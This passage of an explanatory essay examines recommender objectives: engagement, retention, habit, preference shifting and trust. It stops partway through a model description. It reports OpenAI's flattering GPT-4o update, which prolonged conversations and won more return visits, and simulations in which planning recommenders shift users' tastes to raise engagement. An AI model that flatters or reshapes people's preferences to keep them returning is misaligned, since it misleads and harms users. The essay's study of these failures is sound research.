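The paper's tests use synthetic data generated from the model. With about a million simulated sessions, the method recovered a user's tastes well when moreishness faded four times as fast as utility, but badly when both faded at the same speed. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions, so a real platform would have to pool data from similar users, as the paper suggests. Ranking by estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation, while ranking by engagement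 achieved only about half of that, even when the user's two sets of tastes conflicted only slightly. These results show that the method works if people behave as they do in the model, but nobody has yet tested this on a real platform.

### When short and long tests disagree

Experiments on real platforms support the weaker claim that a change can reduce engagement now and increase use later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. When YouTube later ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a group without the change.

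Facebook's two-year holdout showed the same pattern in reverse, since removing quality terms raised activity at first and lowered it later.

The two effects can easily appear at different speeds. If a platform removes tabloid videos, people might immediately watch 0.5% less per visit but, because the feed is better, visit 0.3% more often with each month that passes. A two-week launch test would show only a loss, even though total watch time would break even in the second month and be about 0.4% higher after three.

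Longer tests don't always reverse the results of short ones. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. The favourable examples also deserve some caution. The YouTube results come from one of its own executives, without sample sizes or margins of error, and companies have more reason to publicise cases in which waiting improved the results. The Facebook result is less likely to reflect this bias because it came out through internal documents and a journalist's book.

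If the pattern is real, it also creates a problem for surrogate rewards. Pinterest chooses its ranking weights so that more users return while immediate engagement stays level. If YouTube had applied a similar rule to watch time after three weeks, it would not have demoted tabloid videos.

### Retention on a job site

A recommender can also try to keep people by changing who gets opportunities. On Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site, recruiters see a ranked list of candidates and invite some of them to talk. The site used to rank candidates by the chance of a match, which is the chance that the recruiter invites them multiplied by the chance that they reply. This produced many matches, but mostly for people who already had plenty. Candidates with very few matches were much more likely to leave, while an extra match did little to keep those who already had several.

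In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) tested a ranking that boosts candidates with fewer than three recent invitations. The boost applies only if the candidate is a reasonable match for the job, and it shrinks each time the candidate appears near the top of a recruiter's list. For example, a starting boost of 0.2 that shrinks by 10% each time would fall to 0.07 after ten such appearances.

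The trial ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The researchers counted candidates as having left if they had used the site in the four weeks before the trial but not during it. The odds of leaving were 4.3% lower with the new ranking. If 20% of candidates would otherwise have left, a reduction of that size would lower the share to 19.3%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.128), and neither was a 5.4% rise in total matches. The researchers also found no sign that the change drove companies away.

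The trial may have understated the effect because the researchers assigned recruiters, not candidates, to groups, and about 14,000 of the roughly 20,000 candidates in each group also appeared in the other group's lists. Among those who appeared in only one group's lists, the odds of leaving were 5.2% lower, but this smaller comparison was not significant either. The measure of success is also flawed for a job site, because a candidate who stopped logging in after finding a job counted as a loss.

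## Does coming back show that people are better off?

Someone who opens an app again has chosen it over whatever else they could have done at that moment. For many services this is good evidence that people benefit, because they soon stop using a map that gets them lost. But people also return out of habit, or because everyone they know is there. And they may have no reason to return once a service has solved their problem.

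### Habit

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a lack of self-control. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and a lack of self-control means that people use more than they would have chosen in advance. A habit can be harmless or even useful, such as practising the piano every evening. But when people also lack self-control, each lapse makes the next one more likely.

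Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021) measured both in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed software that recorded how long they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. The researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not override them immediately.

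The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. These people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Some of people's ordinary use therefore results from their earlier use.

The limits were optional, but they still cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who already used the apps exactly as much as they wanted would have no reason to pay for help using them less.

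Habit raises unwanted use above 22 minutes a day in the long run. The effect of the payments fell by a little over a third between the two later periods, from 19 minutes to 12. At that rate of decline, the later reductions would total about 52 minutes, nearly as much as the original 56. Each minute of use would then lead to about 0.9 minutes of further use, so 22 unwanted minutes a day would build up to about 42. The researchers' full model gives 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

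Participants varied widely around that average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper on the same experiment, reports that poor self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimates also depend on the model's assumptions, such as how the effect of past use fades. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and short videos have become much more popular since. The researchers measured minutes, not visits, so we can't tell what share of return visits is unwanted. But over 70% of participants said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which suggests that habit affects visits too.

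People can use an app more than they would like and still be better off with it than without it. The policy paper estimates that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year, while studies of individual platforms put the benefit of each at $50 billion to over $300 billion. Regular return is therefore reasonable evidence that people are better off having the app. It is much weaker evidence that they benefit from an extra visit, which matters because a ranking system that optimises for return is designed to produce extra visits.

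Habit also limits what long experiments can show. Habits take time to build, so a change that makes people check an app compulsively may look better after six months than after two weeks. The model by Agarwal and colleagues infers benefit from when people return, but it doesn't solve this problem because it explicitly leaves out long-term addiction.

### Staying because others stay

People may also return to a platform they would rather nobody used. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2024). They asked students how much they would have to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks in different circumstances. Some answers could lead to real payments, so students had a reason to answer honestly.

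| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when the other participants at their university have also been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants at their university, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |

Most users wanted to be paid to leave if everyone else stayed, but 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave together.

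The average user would pay $24 for a campus without TikTok, but would need to be paid $55 to leave while everyone else stays. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to them, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and leaving alone is worth −$79. They keep using it because leaving alone would be worse. Their return visits show that they prefer using TikTok to being left out, but not that they are better off because it exists.

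This gives a platform a way to make users come back more while making them worse off. Suppose a new feature makes it more obvious who is missing from a conversation, which lowers the value of being on the app by $5 and of being off it by $10. The average user's value is now −$29 on the app and would be −$89 if they left alone, so they need $60 to leave instead of $55, even though they like the app less. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to make such changes.

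*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason people gave for staying on a platform they wished didn't exist. It was the main reason given by 76% of these users on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without map apps, where other people's use matters much less, so the results for TikTok and Instagram don't simply reflect a general dislike of phones or technology companies.

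The exact percentages are less reliable. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. A four-week shutdown on one campus also differs from a world without the platform, since a student might welcome a month's break from TikTok but not want to lose it for good. When the researchers asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform, which reverses the order of the two apps. Still, the researchers found with both methods that many students regularly use a platform they wish did not exist.

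### When success means leaving

For some services, a user who never returns may be the best possible result. In the 2026 essay *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes building a recommender for a job site about twelve years earlier. It suggested jobs that had interested people with similar histories. To measure how similar two people were, it estimated the number of jobs both had viewed divided by the number either had viewed. If each had viewed ten jobs and five were the same, the similarity was 5/15, or a third.

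Griffith sees return visits to a job site as a sign of failure, and thinks the simple method worked because employers paid for the site. Employers wanted to hire people who would suit the job and stay in it, and applicants wanted a job like that too.

Dating apps have the same measure of success, but their users pay, and stop paying once they find a partner. If a subscription costs $20 a month, someone who finds a partner in the first month pays $20, and someone who searches for a year pays $240. Quick success would be equally profitable only if each subscriber who left after a month brought in eleven more customers who also paid for one month.

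Griffith gives no evidence that dating apps hold back good matches, and an app with a reputation for failure would find it hard to attract customers. The essay also warns about job sites, describing one whose recommendation page earned no money and at one point cost the company thousands of dollars a day by drawing people away from the paid search page. Even though employers paid for the service, the best page for applicants was not the most profitable one.

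*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a society in which satisfied people stop needing recommendations. Each member either cooperates with their neighbours or cheats them. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Members tend to copy neighbours who score higher. Members can ask the recommender to replace a neighbour who cheats, but nobody asks to replace a cooperator.

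Carvalho wanted to study retention as a reward and measured it by the number of requests. A recommender that maximises requests does well when cheating persists, and in most of the simulations these recommenders left few cooperators. The exception was a society of 30 people, where about half still cooperated under the best of these recommenders. Recommenders trained to increase cooperation did better. But members could not stop using the recommender in these simulations, so they test repeated demand more than retention.

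In a further simulation, Carvalho used simple rules instead of trained recommenders and let members switch to the rule of a more successful neighbour. When everyone used the rule that represented an engagement maximiser, 6% of members cooperated at the end. When a tenth of them started with a rule that suggested only cooperators, that rule spread to 56% of members, and 47% cooperated. Competition therefore greatly increased cooperation, but members who switched kept all their neighbours, whereas someone who leaves Instagram can lose touch with friends there. That prospect kept the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study from leaving.

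### Changing people to suit the feed

A system optimised over a long enough period can also increase return by changing what people want. Suppose a viewer watches 50% of the documentaries a site recommends and 30% of the football clips, but would become a fan after ten recommended clips and then watch 80%. A system optimised only for the next video would recommend a documentary. Over 100 recommendations, though, documentaries would get 50 views and football would get 75, with 3 from the first ten clips and 72 from the other ninety. Football would get more views over any period of 17 recommendations or more.

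Reinforcement learning can find such a sequence without any concept of taste, as long as some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, or people with those tastes may behave more predictably. A survey might not reveal the problem, because the new fan would sincerely report enjoying the football.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes shift toward what they expect the feed to offer. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which meant a system could gain engagement by moving users toward those tastes. They then scored users' choices by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

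| System | By tastes at the time | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with the safeguard | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead did best on ordinary engagement, shown in the first column. But judged by users' original tastes, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The system that considered only the next choice moved users in the same direction, but less far. Making a system short-sighted, a protection other researchers have proposed, would therefore reduce the problem but not remove it.

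As a safeguard, Carroll and colleagues train the system on the sum of all three scores, so that it gains little from content people enjoy only because the feed has changed them. A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change under a new system. The safeguard still worked when they trained the recommender on this model's predictions. Engagement fell by 30% in the table and by 14% with the inferred tastes, losses that few companies would accept, though the researchers describe them as slight.

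The safeguard also flags some welcome changes as suspicious. Someone who comes to love opera because a site kept suggesting it has moved away from their starting tastes, but may be glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their list of safe changes is incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems.

There is very little evidence of how often this happens outside simulations. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice, and they had designed their own simulation so that manipulation would benefit the system. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X shows that a feed can change whom people follow and some of their political views, but not that the algorithm caused these changes because they made people easier to satisfy. To test that, researchers would have to compare a system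 trained on long-run return with one trained only on immediate responses, and track people's tastes under both.

### A chatbot that people came back to

ChatGPT doesn't rank a feed, but OpenAI has to choose between versions of it, and the company soon withdrew one that had done well on return rates. In April 2025 OpenAI was testing updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that, according to four employees, users in the tests preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

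The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too flattering and too prone to prolonging conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and one received a reply saying that a café selling soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI began returning to an earlier version three days later.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), concentrates on training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and that it went ahead because the users who tried the model in tests seemed to like it. The account lists "usage patterns" among the things these tests measure but doesn't mention return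 rates.

The two accounts are compatible, because one is mainly about how OpenAI trained the model and the other is about how it chose which version to release. Neither describes a model trained to maximise user return. If the employees are right, the flattering version scored better on return, which shows that return can fail as a check on quality.

OpenAI first said that GPT-4o had become sycophantic because the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in a post on its forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A longer test might have helped if most people tire of flattery, but some people grow more attached over time. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of users were still choosing it every day, and some protested that the newer model was cold, according to Fortune (2026). Any measure of whether people come back would count these users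 as successes, whether the model was helping them or they had become dependent on it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and described people who came back daily for many hours. They also reported on a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That could be because heavy use harms people, because people who are already struggling use ChatGPT more, or both. Whatever the reason, coming back often was not a sign that someone was doing well.

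OpenAI has continued to use the measure. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and pays attention to whether they return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a model that flattered users less, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

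### Correcting for habit and regret

One way to correct for this is to subtract the use that people would rather avoid. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. A platform could apply this to two feeds by offering a random group of each feed's users an easy way to limit their time. Suppose people without the offer spend 100 minutes a day on feed A and 90 on feed B, while those offered limits spend 70 and 85. Feed B then gets more of the use that people choose in advance, even though feed A gets more use overall.

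Allcott and colleagues did not compare feeds in their experiment, so this would apply their method to a new purpose. The method would also miss some unwanted use, because people don't fully anticipate their own behaviour. Participants without limits underestimated their app use over the next three weeks by about 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use.

A platform could also ask people later whether they were glad they had watched something. Griffith discusses a proposal by the research group Forethought to rank items by what people would endorse days or weeks afterwards. This could catch regrets that a survey taken at the time would miss.

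But regret would not reveal every problem. A student who uses TikTok to avoid being left out has no reason to regret it, since being the only one to stay away would have been worse. To detect this problem, the platform would have to ask whether the student would prefer that nobody used it. Someone whose tastes the feed has changed may have no regrets either. And a job site would have to contact people who had left, because those who found work no longer visit.

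Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose a system that learns when to suggest that a user take a break. They adapt a model from ecology, in which predators that eat too much of their prey eventually starve. Here visits use up the user's interest, which recovers when the user rests:

rate of change of λ = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

rate of change of z = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

The visit rate is λ, and z is the user's interest, from 0 to 1. On a share p of visits, the system suggests a break instead of showing content. The other letters are how quickly visits decline without good content (α), how strongly good content encourages them (β), how quickly interest recovers (γ) and how quickly content uses it up (δ). Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which interest and visits settle:

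z = α/(β(1 − p))

λ = γ(1 − z)/(δ(1 − p))

Suppose α/β is 0.25 and γ/δ is 12 visits a day. Without breaks, interest settles at 0.25 and the user visits 9 times a day. If the system suggests a break on half of all visits, interest settles at 0.5 and visits rise to 12 a day. But only 6 of those visits show content, a third fewer than the 9 without breaks. Under these equations, breaks increase visits only if interest would otherwise settle below 0.5, and they always reduce how much content the user sees.

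Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on two real datasets, where it clearly beat systems based only on immediate engagement. But the method still optimises long-term engagement. It suggests a break when it predicts that resting will make the user come back more often, so it could also keep someone from losing interest and leaving an app they would be better off without.

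Allcott and colleagues let users set their own daily limits on app use. Some participants who reached their limit could extend it, but only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes. The researchers reason that temptation fades quickly, so a decision about using an app in a few minutes should be closer to what the person would have chosen in advance. A short delay also lets someone with a good reason continue, while a limit that nobody can extend may lead people to stop using the tool.

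## What would optimising for trust involve?

If trust means being ready to rely on a recommendation without checking it, a customer who buys from the same shop every month but looks up each product elsewhere before paying doesn't trust the shop. Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than the user, and means deserving that reliance. Either can exist without the other, since customers may trust a smooth salesman who hasn't earned it, or check everything an honest new shop recommends.

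A company that optimises for trust can raise it by improving its system's advice, but also by making the advice sound more confident or hiding mistakes. A good objective would therefore reward trust only where it is warranted.

### Three ways to measure trust

The most direct method is to ask people. But they can report only what they have noticed, and a customer rarely finds out which better product the shop left out.

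In surveys, customers can also report more trust in recommendations that ignore their tastes. *Does the Users’ Tendency to Seek Information Affect Recommender Systems’ Performance?* (Panniello, Ardito and Messeni Petruzzelli, 2017) describes an experiment with customers of a European comics publisher. Some received suggestions similar to comics they had liked before, and others received random ones. Customers who usually decide for themselves what to buy trusted the random suggestions more. The personalised suggestions were no more accurate for these customers, so their answers weren't unreasonable, but a shop that maximised their reported trust would have recommended comics to them at random.

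A company can also count how often people follow its advice, but people may follow it because it is at the top of the page or because they can't judge it. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which recommendations worked more by changing what people believed about a product than by bringing it to their attention. The effect on beliefs drove consumption most among less experienced consumers, who are probably also the least able to judge the advice.

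A less obvious measure of trust is whether users give honest signals. Someone who trusts a music app can skip songs they dislike and play ones they enjoy without worrying about how this will affect their recommendations, while someone who doesn't may avoid a favourite song for fear of being recommended too many like it. This is hard to measure because the platform only has data on behaviour, and can't easily tell a song someone dislikes from one they like but are avoiding. People may also behave honestly because they don't know they are being tracked, rather than because they trust the platform.

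### How distrust spoils the data

The idea of honest signals comes from *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2022), which treats recommendation as a game where the platform and the user take turns. The platform chooses what to show, the user chooses how to respond, and each receives a payoff. A response is truthful if it is the best one for the user at that moment, ignoring its effect on later recommendations. The user trusts the platform if responding truthfully every time is also the user's best long-run strategy.

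One of their examples is a person who enjoys Facebook but doesn't want it to work out their height. The person's payoff is:

payoff = enjoyment of the items + λ × log |platform's estimate of height − true height|

λ measures how much the person cares about keeping the secret. The paper prints a minus sign before λ, but its argument requires a plus, because a minus would reward the person for being found out. The person's penalty keeps growing as the platform's estimate improves. With λ at 1 and height on a suitable scale, the penalty is about 2.3 when the estimate is off by 0.1 and 4.6 when it is off by 0.01.

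If this person responds truthfully, the platform eventually learns their height. They therefore do better by skipping anything that would reveal it, such as clothes for tall people, even when they like the item. This keeps their height secret but misleads the platform about their tastes, so its other recommendations get worse too. The platform can fix this by showing them only items unrelated to height. It gives up some information, but the person can then respond honestly to everything it shows them.

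The other example is a person who wants a serious drama on 70% of evenings and a silly comedy on the rest. Suppose a film site shows three titles at a time and assumes that everyone has one fixed taste. It may gradually favour dramas until it shows nothing else, or it may learn the average of the two moods and recommend comedy-dramas, which this person never wants.

If the site shows only dramas, the person's best strategy is to use it on drama evenings and look elsewhere for comedies. In this model, the site's payoff is the number of films the person watches, up to three an evening. The person wants drama on 70% of evenings, so the site's average payoff is 2.1. If the site lets the person say which mood they are in and learns a separate taste for each, its payoff is three every evening, and the person gets comedies as well.

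Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, add that strategic behaviour can help a platform when its interests are close to the user's. Someone who presses "like" only on songs they want more of gives the app useful guidance. The harm comes when the platform wants to change its algorithm. Suppose a user never clicks on cat videos because the present algorithm would then fill the feed with them. Engineers would infer from the data that the user dislikes cat videos and expect a new algorithm that shows one a day to fail, even though the user would gladly click on it.

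The paper proves that such predictions can be about as wrong as possible even when the new algorithm is very close to the old one. It doesn't show that such cases are common, and it assumes users know exactly how the algorithm works.

Platforms might try to avoid the problem by tracking behaviour people are less likely to control, such as how long they pause on a post. But users who learn about this can change how they scroll.

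Cen and colleagues instead call a platform trustworthy if it meets two conditions. Users must have nothing to gain from strategic behaviour, and those who respond truthfully must receive at least some minimum benefit in the long run. Without the second condition, a site that shows only videos everyone hates would qualify, because its users would have no reason to behave strategically. A platform can move toward this standard by giving users several algorithms to choose from and a way to correct it. It may have little reason to do so if its users are unlikely to leave, or if it doesn't rely much on their data for predictions.

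### Do people behave strategically?

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They analysed the behaviour of 657 people in two five-minute sessions. The songs were always random, so only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personalised recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read nothing new.

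People who read about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who read about listening time. People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped three more within the first five seconds.

Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask. Cen and colleagues reply that people who read about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than those who read nothing new, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. This is a fair point, but if people were responding only to improve their recommendations, the instructions should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations, and they had no clearly larger effect. The comparison between people who did and didn't expect recommendations is better evidence, because telling people whether to expect them didn't suggest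 which buttons to press.

The experiment shows that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, but not that they distrust it. Someone who rates more songs because ratings count is cooperating. In the survey afterwards, some participants described sending misleading signals. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to get more punk. Another clicked "like" on videos they disliked, and left the room while other videos played, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

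About 47% of participants clearly described such strategies in their everyday use of platforms, and 28% clearly didn't. These figures are rough because the question suggested examples of strategic behaviour and the researchers used ChatGPT to sort the answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points around the 47%.

### Why following advice proves little

A customer can understand exactly how a shop chooses its recommendations, follow every one, and still gain nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) presents a model that implies this. In its main example, a prosecutor chooses which tests and witnesses to use but must report the results truthfully. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the right investigation, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

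The same reasoning applies to a shop. Suppose 40% of products suit a buyer, who gains 1 point from buying a product that suits them and loses 1 point from buying one that doesn't. The buyer will buy a product if it has at least a 50% chance of suiting them. Without advice the chance is 40%, so they buy nothing.

An honest shop recommends only the suitable products, while a tilted shop recommends those and two thirds of the unsuitable ones. Half of the tilted shop's recommendations are then suitable, which is just enough for the buyer to keep following them.

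| Per 100 products | No advice | Honest shop | Tilted shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Share of recommendations followed | None to follow | 100% | 100% |
| Suitable products bought | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Unsuitable products bought | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Buyer's net gain | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The tilted shop sells twice as much as the honest one, but its customers are no better off than they would be without any advice. Yet customers of both shops follow every recommendation. The tilted shop is honest about the 20 products it doesn't recommend, none of which suits the buyer, and this makes its recommendations believable. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare it to a car salesman who tells some people not to buy a particular car.

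The model assumes that the buyer knows the shop's rule and that the shop sticks to it. Real customers rarely know the rule, so a real shop could leave them worse off than if it gave no advice.

Independent information helps buyers less when the shop can adapt to it. Suppose free reviews expose a quarter of the unsuitable products the shop recommends. If the shop keeps its rule, buyers avoid 10 of the 40 bad purchases and end up 10 points ahead. But a shop that knows about the reviews can recommend 53 unsuitable products instead of 40. The reviews expose 13 of them, customers buy the other 40, and their net gain is zero again. With these numbers, reviews must expose more than a third of the unsuitable recommendations to protect buyers from a shop that adapts.

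### Profit and trust in live tests

Shops don't seem to lose trust quickly when their recommendations give weight to profit. *Incorporating Profit Margins into Recommender Systems* (Panniello, Gorgoglione and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised field experiment comparing a recommender that took profit margins into account with an ordinary one. The profit-based version earned more, and customers used it and bought from it as much as the ordinary one. A survey afterwards found no significant difference in trust. Customers' trust was higher when recommendations were more accurate and more varied.

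Three of the same researchers reported in a later paper, *The impact of profit incentives on the relevance of online recommendations* (Panniello, Hill and Gorgoglione, 2016), that balancing accuracy and profit increased purchases without affecting trust. The later paper probably draws on the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The profit-based recommendations may have been nearly as good for customers as the ordinary ones, or customers may not have been able to see what they were missing. The trust survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a study of films on demand gives some idea of how much people can lose. For *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems* (2021), Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company that randomly varied the prices and screen positions of films for more than 600,000 households over half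 a year. Viewers were less sensitive to price when a film was in a prominent position, so the company could profit by choosing which films to put there.

In simulations based on these results, the most profitable ranking left consumers with 8.4% less surplus than the ranking that was best for them. For some sets of films, the loss reached 28.7%. The profit-maximising ranking was no worse for consumers than several methods in common use, so a company could adopt it without viewers noticing any decline. Zhang and colleagues point out that consumers can discover they are getting second-best suggestions only by searching further, which takes effort.

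Trust may still fall over a longer period. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, start from the concern that customers accept poorer recommendations for a while and then lose trust. In the film experiment, the effect of prominent positions on price sensitivity weakened over time, which is some sign of learning. A company that surveys trust a few weeks after a change could easily miss a slow decline.

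### A number too noisy to use

Even a company that wanted to optimise for trust would struggle to measure it. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners about Chinese platforms for restaurants, travel and other local services. The users thought the platforms were doing too little about trustworthiness. The paper's review of earlier work lists several standard measures of accuracy, such as the click-through rate. It also lists ways to improve trustworthiness, such as explanations and customer reviews, but no comparable measure of it. A team that has to show results in a two-week test will therefore find it easier to work on accuracy.

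Facebook tried to measure something close to trust by asking people whether the company "cares about you". Cunningham and colleagues report that even substantial product changes, tested on large samples, generally had no statistically significant effect on the answers. An internal document from 2020 described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

As with polarisation and retention, small effects take very large samples to detect. Detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 157,000 answers in each of two groups, so if one person in fifty answers, the company has to ask almost 8 million people in each group. The question is also about the company as a whole, so a news story about a data leak could affect the answers more than any change to the ranking.

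### What a trust objective would need

These problems suggest that a company should measure whether its advice deserves trust, rather than how much people trust it. To do that, it would first have to give advice that someone can check. "Recommended for you" makes no testable claim, but a customer or consumer group could look up whether a vacuum cleaner really is "the quietest we sell for under $200". They wouldn't need to check every claim, as long as the company couldn't predict which ones they would choose.

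The company would also have to check how its advice turned out. A shop could count returns and ask a random sample of customers after three months whether a product suited them. In the persuasion example, this would distinguish the honest shop, with 100% suitable recommendations, from the tilted one, with 50%.

However, a success rate alone would reward excessive caution. A shop that recommended only the ten safest of the 40 suitable products would also score 100%. The buyer's net gain per 100 products is a better measure. It is 40 for the honest shop, 10 for the cautious one and zero for the tilted one. Estimating it would require a holdout experiment.

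Neither of these would be enough without limits that the operator can't quietly relax. The better the advice has been, the less people check it, so the more a company can gain by making it worse. A shop that has been honest for a year could start to favour high-margin products and profit for months before customers noticed. The person who hides their height from Facebook has a similar problem, because answering honestly today is safe only if the company still ignores height next year.

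A company could bind itself by publishing a cap on how much profit or paid placement may count in its ranking. It would have to announce any change to the cap in advance and give an outside auditor access to the live system to confirm that the ranking complies.

There is no public evidence that any deployed recommender has all three, though some have parts of them. X publishes its ranking weights, but it can change them at will, and outsiders can't reproduce anyone's feed. Wayfair checked outcomes by comparing return rates over two years, but this was an experiment, not a standard that its rankings had to meet. OpenAI said that merchants' fees did not affect how ChatGPT ranked products, but shoppers couldn't verify this. Binding limits seem to be the rarest of the three, probably because they would take away a company's freedom to change its own ranking.

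## Why do platforms keep engagement objectives, and can law change them?

Most large feeds still rank mainly by engagement, even though platforms' own experiments have exposed many of its weaknesses as an objective. Some people who work on recommenders think companies would switch if they had a good enough measure of user value, while others think companies keep engagement because it is profitable.

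### A missing measure or the wrong incentives?

Ivan Vendrov, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on aligning recommender systems, thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a robust, well-tested measure of user value. In his view, most companies would adopt one even if it somewhat reduced short-term growth.

An engineer on Netflix's recommender has explained why such a measure is hard to define. Netflix's suggestions are clearly better for people than random ones, but it isn't obvious how to measure the remaining room for improvement. Subscribers say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality shows about crime. If recommending more documentaries led more people to cancel, the recommendations might have failed, or those people might be better off without Netflix.

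*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute by academics and people with industry experience, puts more weight on incentives. It points out that advertisers pay for large audiences, investors reward companies that deliver them, and companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use. An app that earns 10 cents in advertising for each hour of viewing gains as much from an hour the viewer regrets as from one the viewer values. A service with a $15 monthly subscription earns nothing extra from either hour, unless the hour affects whether the viewer renews.

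Short product tests add to the problem. If 99% of users never touch a switch that turns off inflammatory political news, adding the switch will barely change the numbers that managers use to judge a team, so engineers have little reason to build it, even if the other 1% would value it highly.

The survey experiments don't show which explanation is right, because better survey answers came with more use. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. If the FTC's allegations are true, Amazon's managers knew that irrelevant advertisements harmed shoppers and showed more of them anyway, so a lack of measurement doesn't explain their decision. YouTube, by contrast, kept demoting tabloid videos even though watch time fell at first, but watch time later recovered, so YouTube didn't have to accept a lasting loss.

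The explanations also reinforce each other. A company that earns money from engagement has less reason to pay for research into a measure that might lead it to accept less engagement. A better measure would probably change many decisions where the change benefits both the company and its users, but far fewer where it would permanently reduce revenue.

### When does serving users pay?

Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, ask when a company that cares only about revenue would still look after its users. Each time someone uses the app in their model, it shows content that brings in revenue and also raises or lowers the person's satisfaction. These effects add up to a running total, x, and a more satisfied person is more likely to keep using the app. The model has three main ingredients:

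- f(x) is the probability that someone who is using the app will also use it at the next step.
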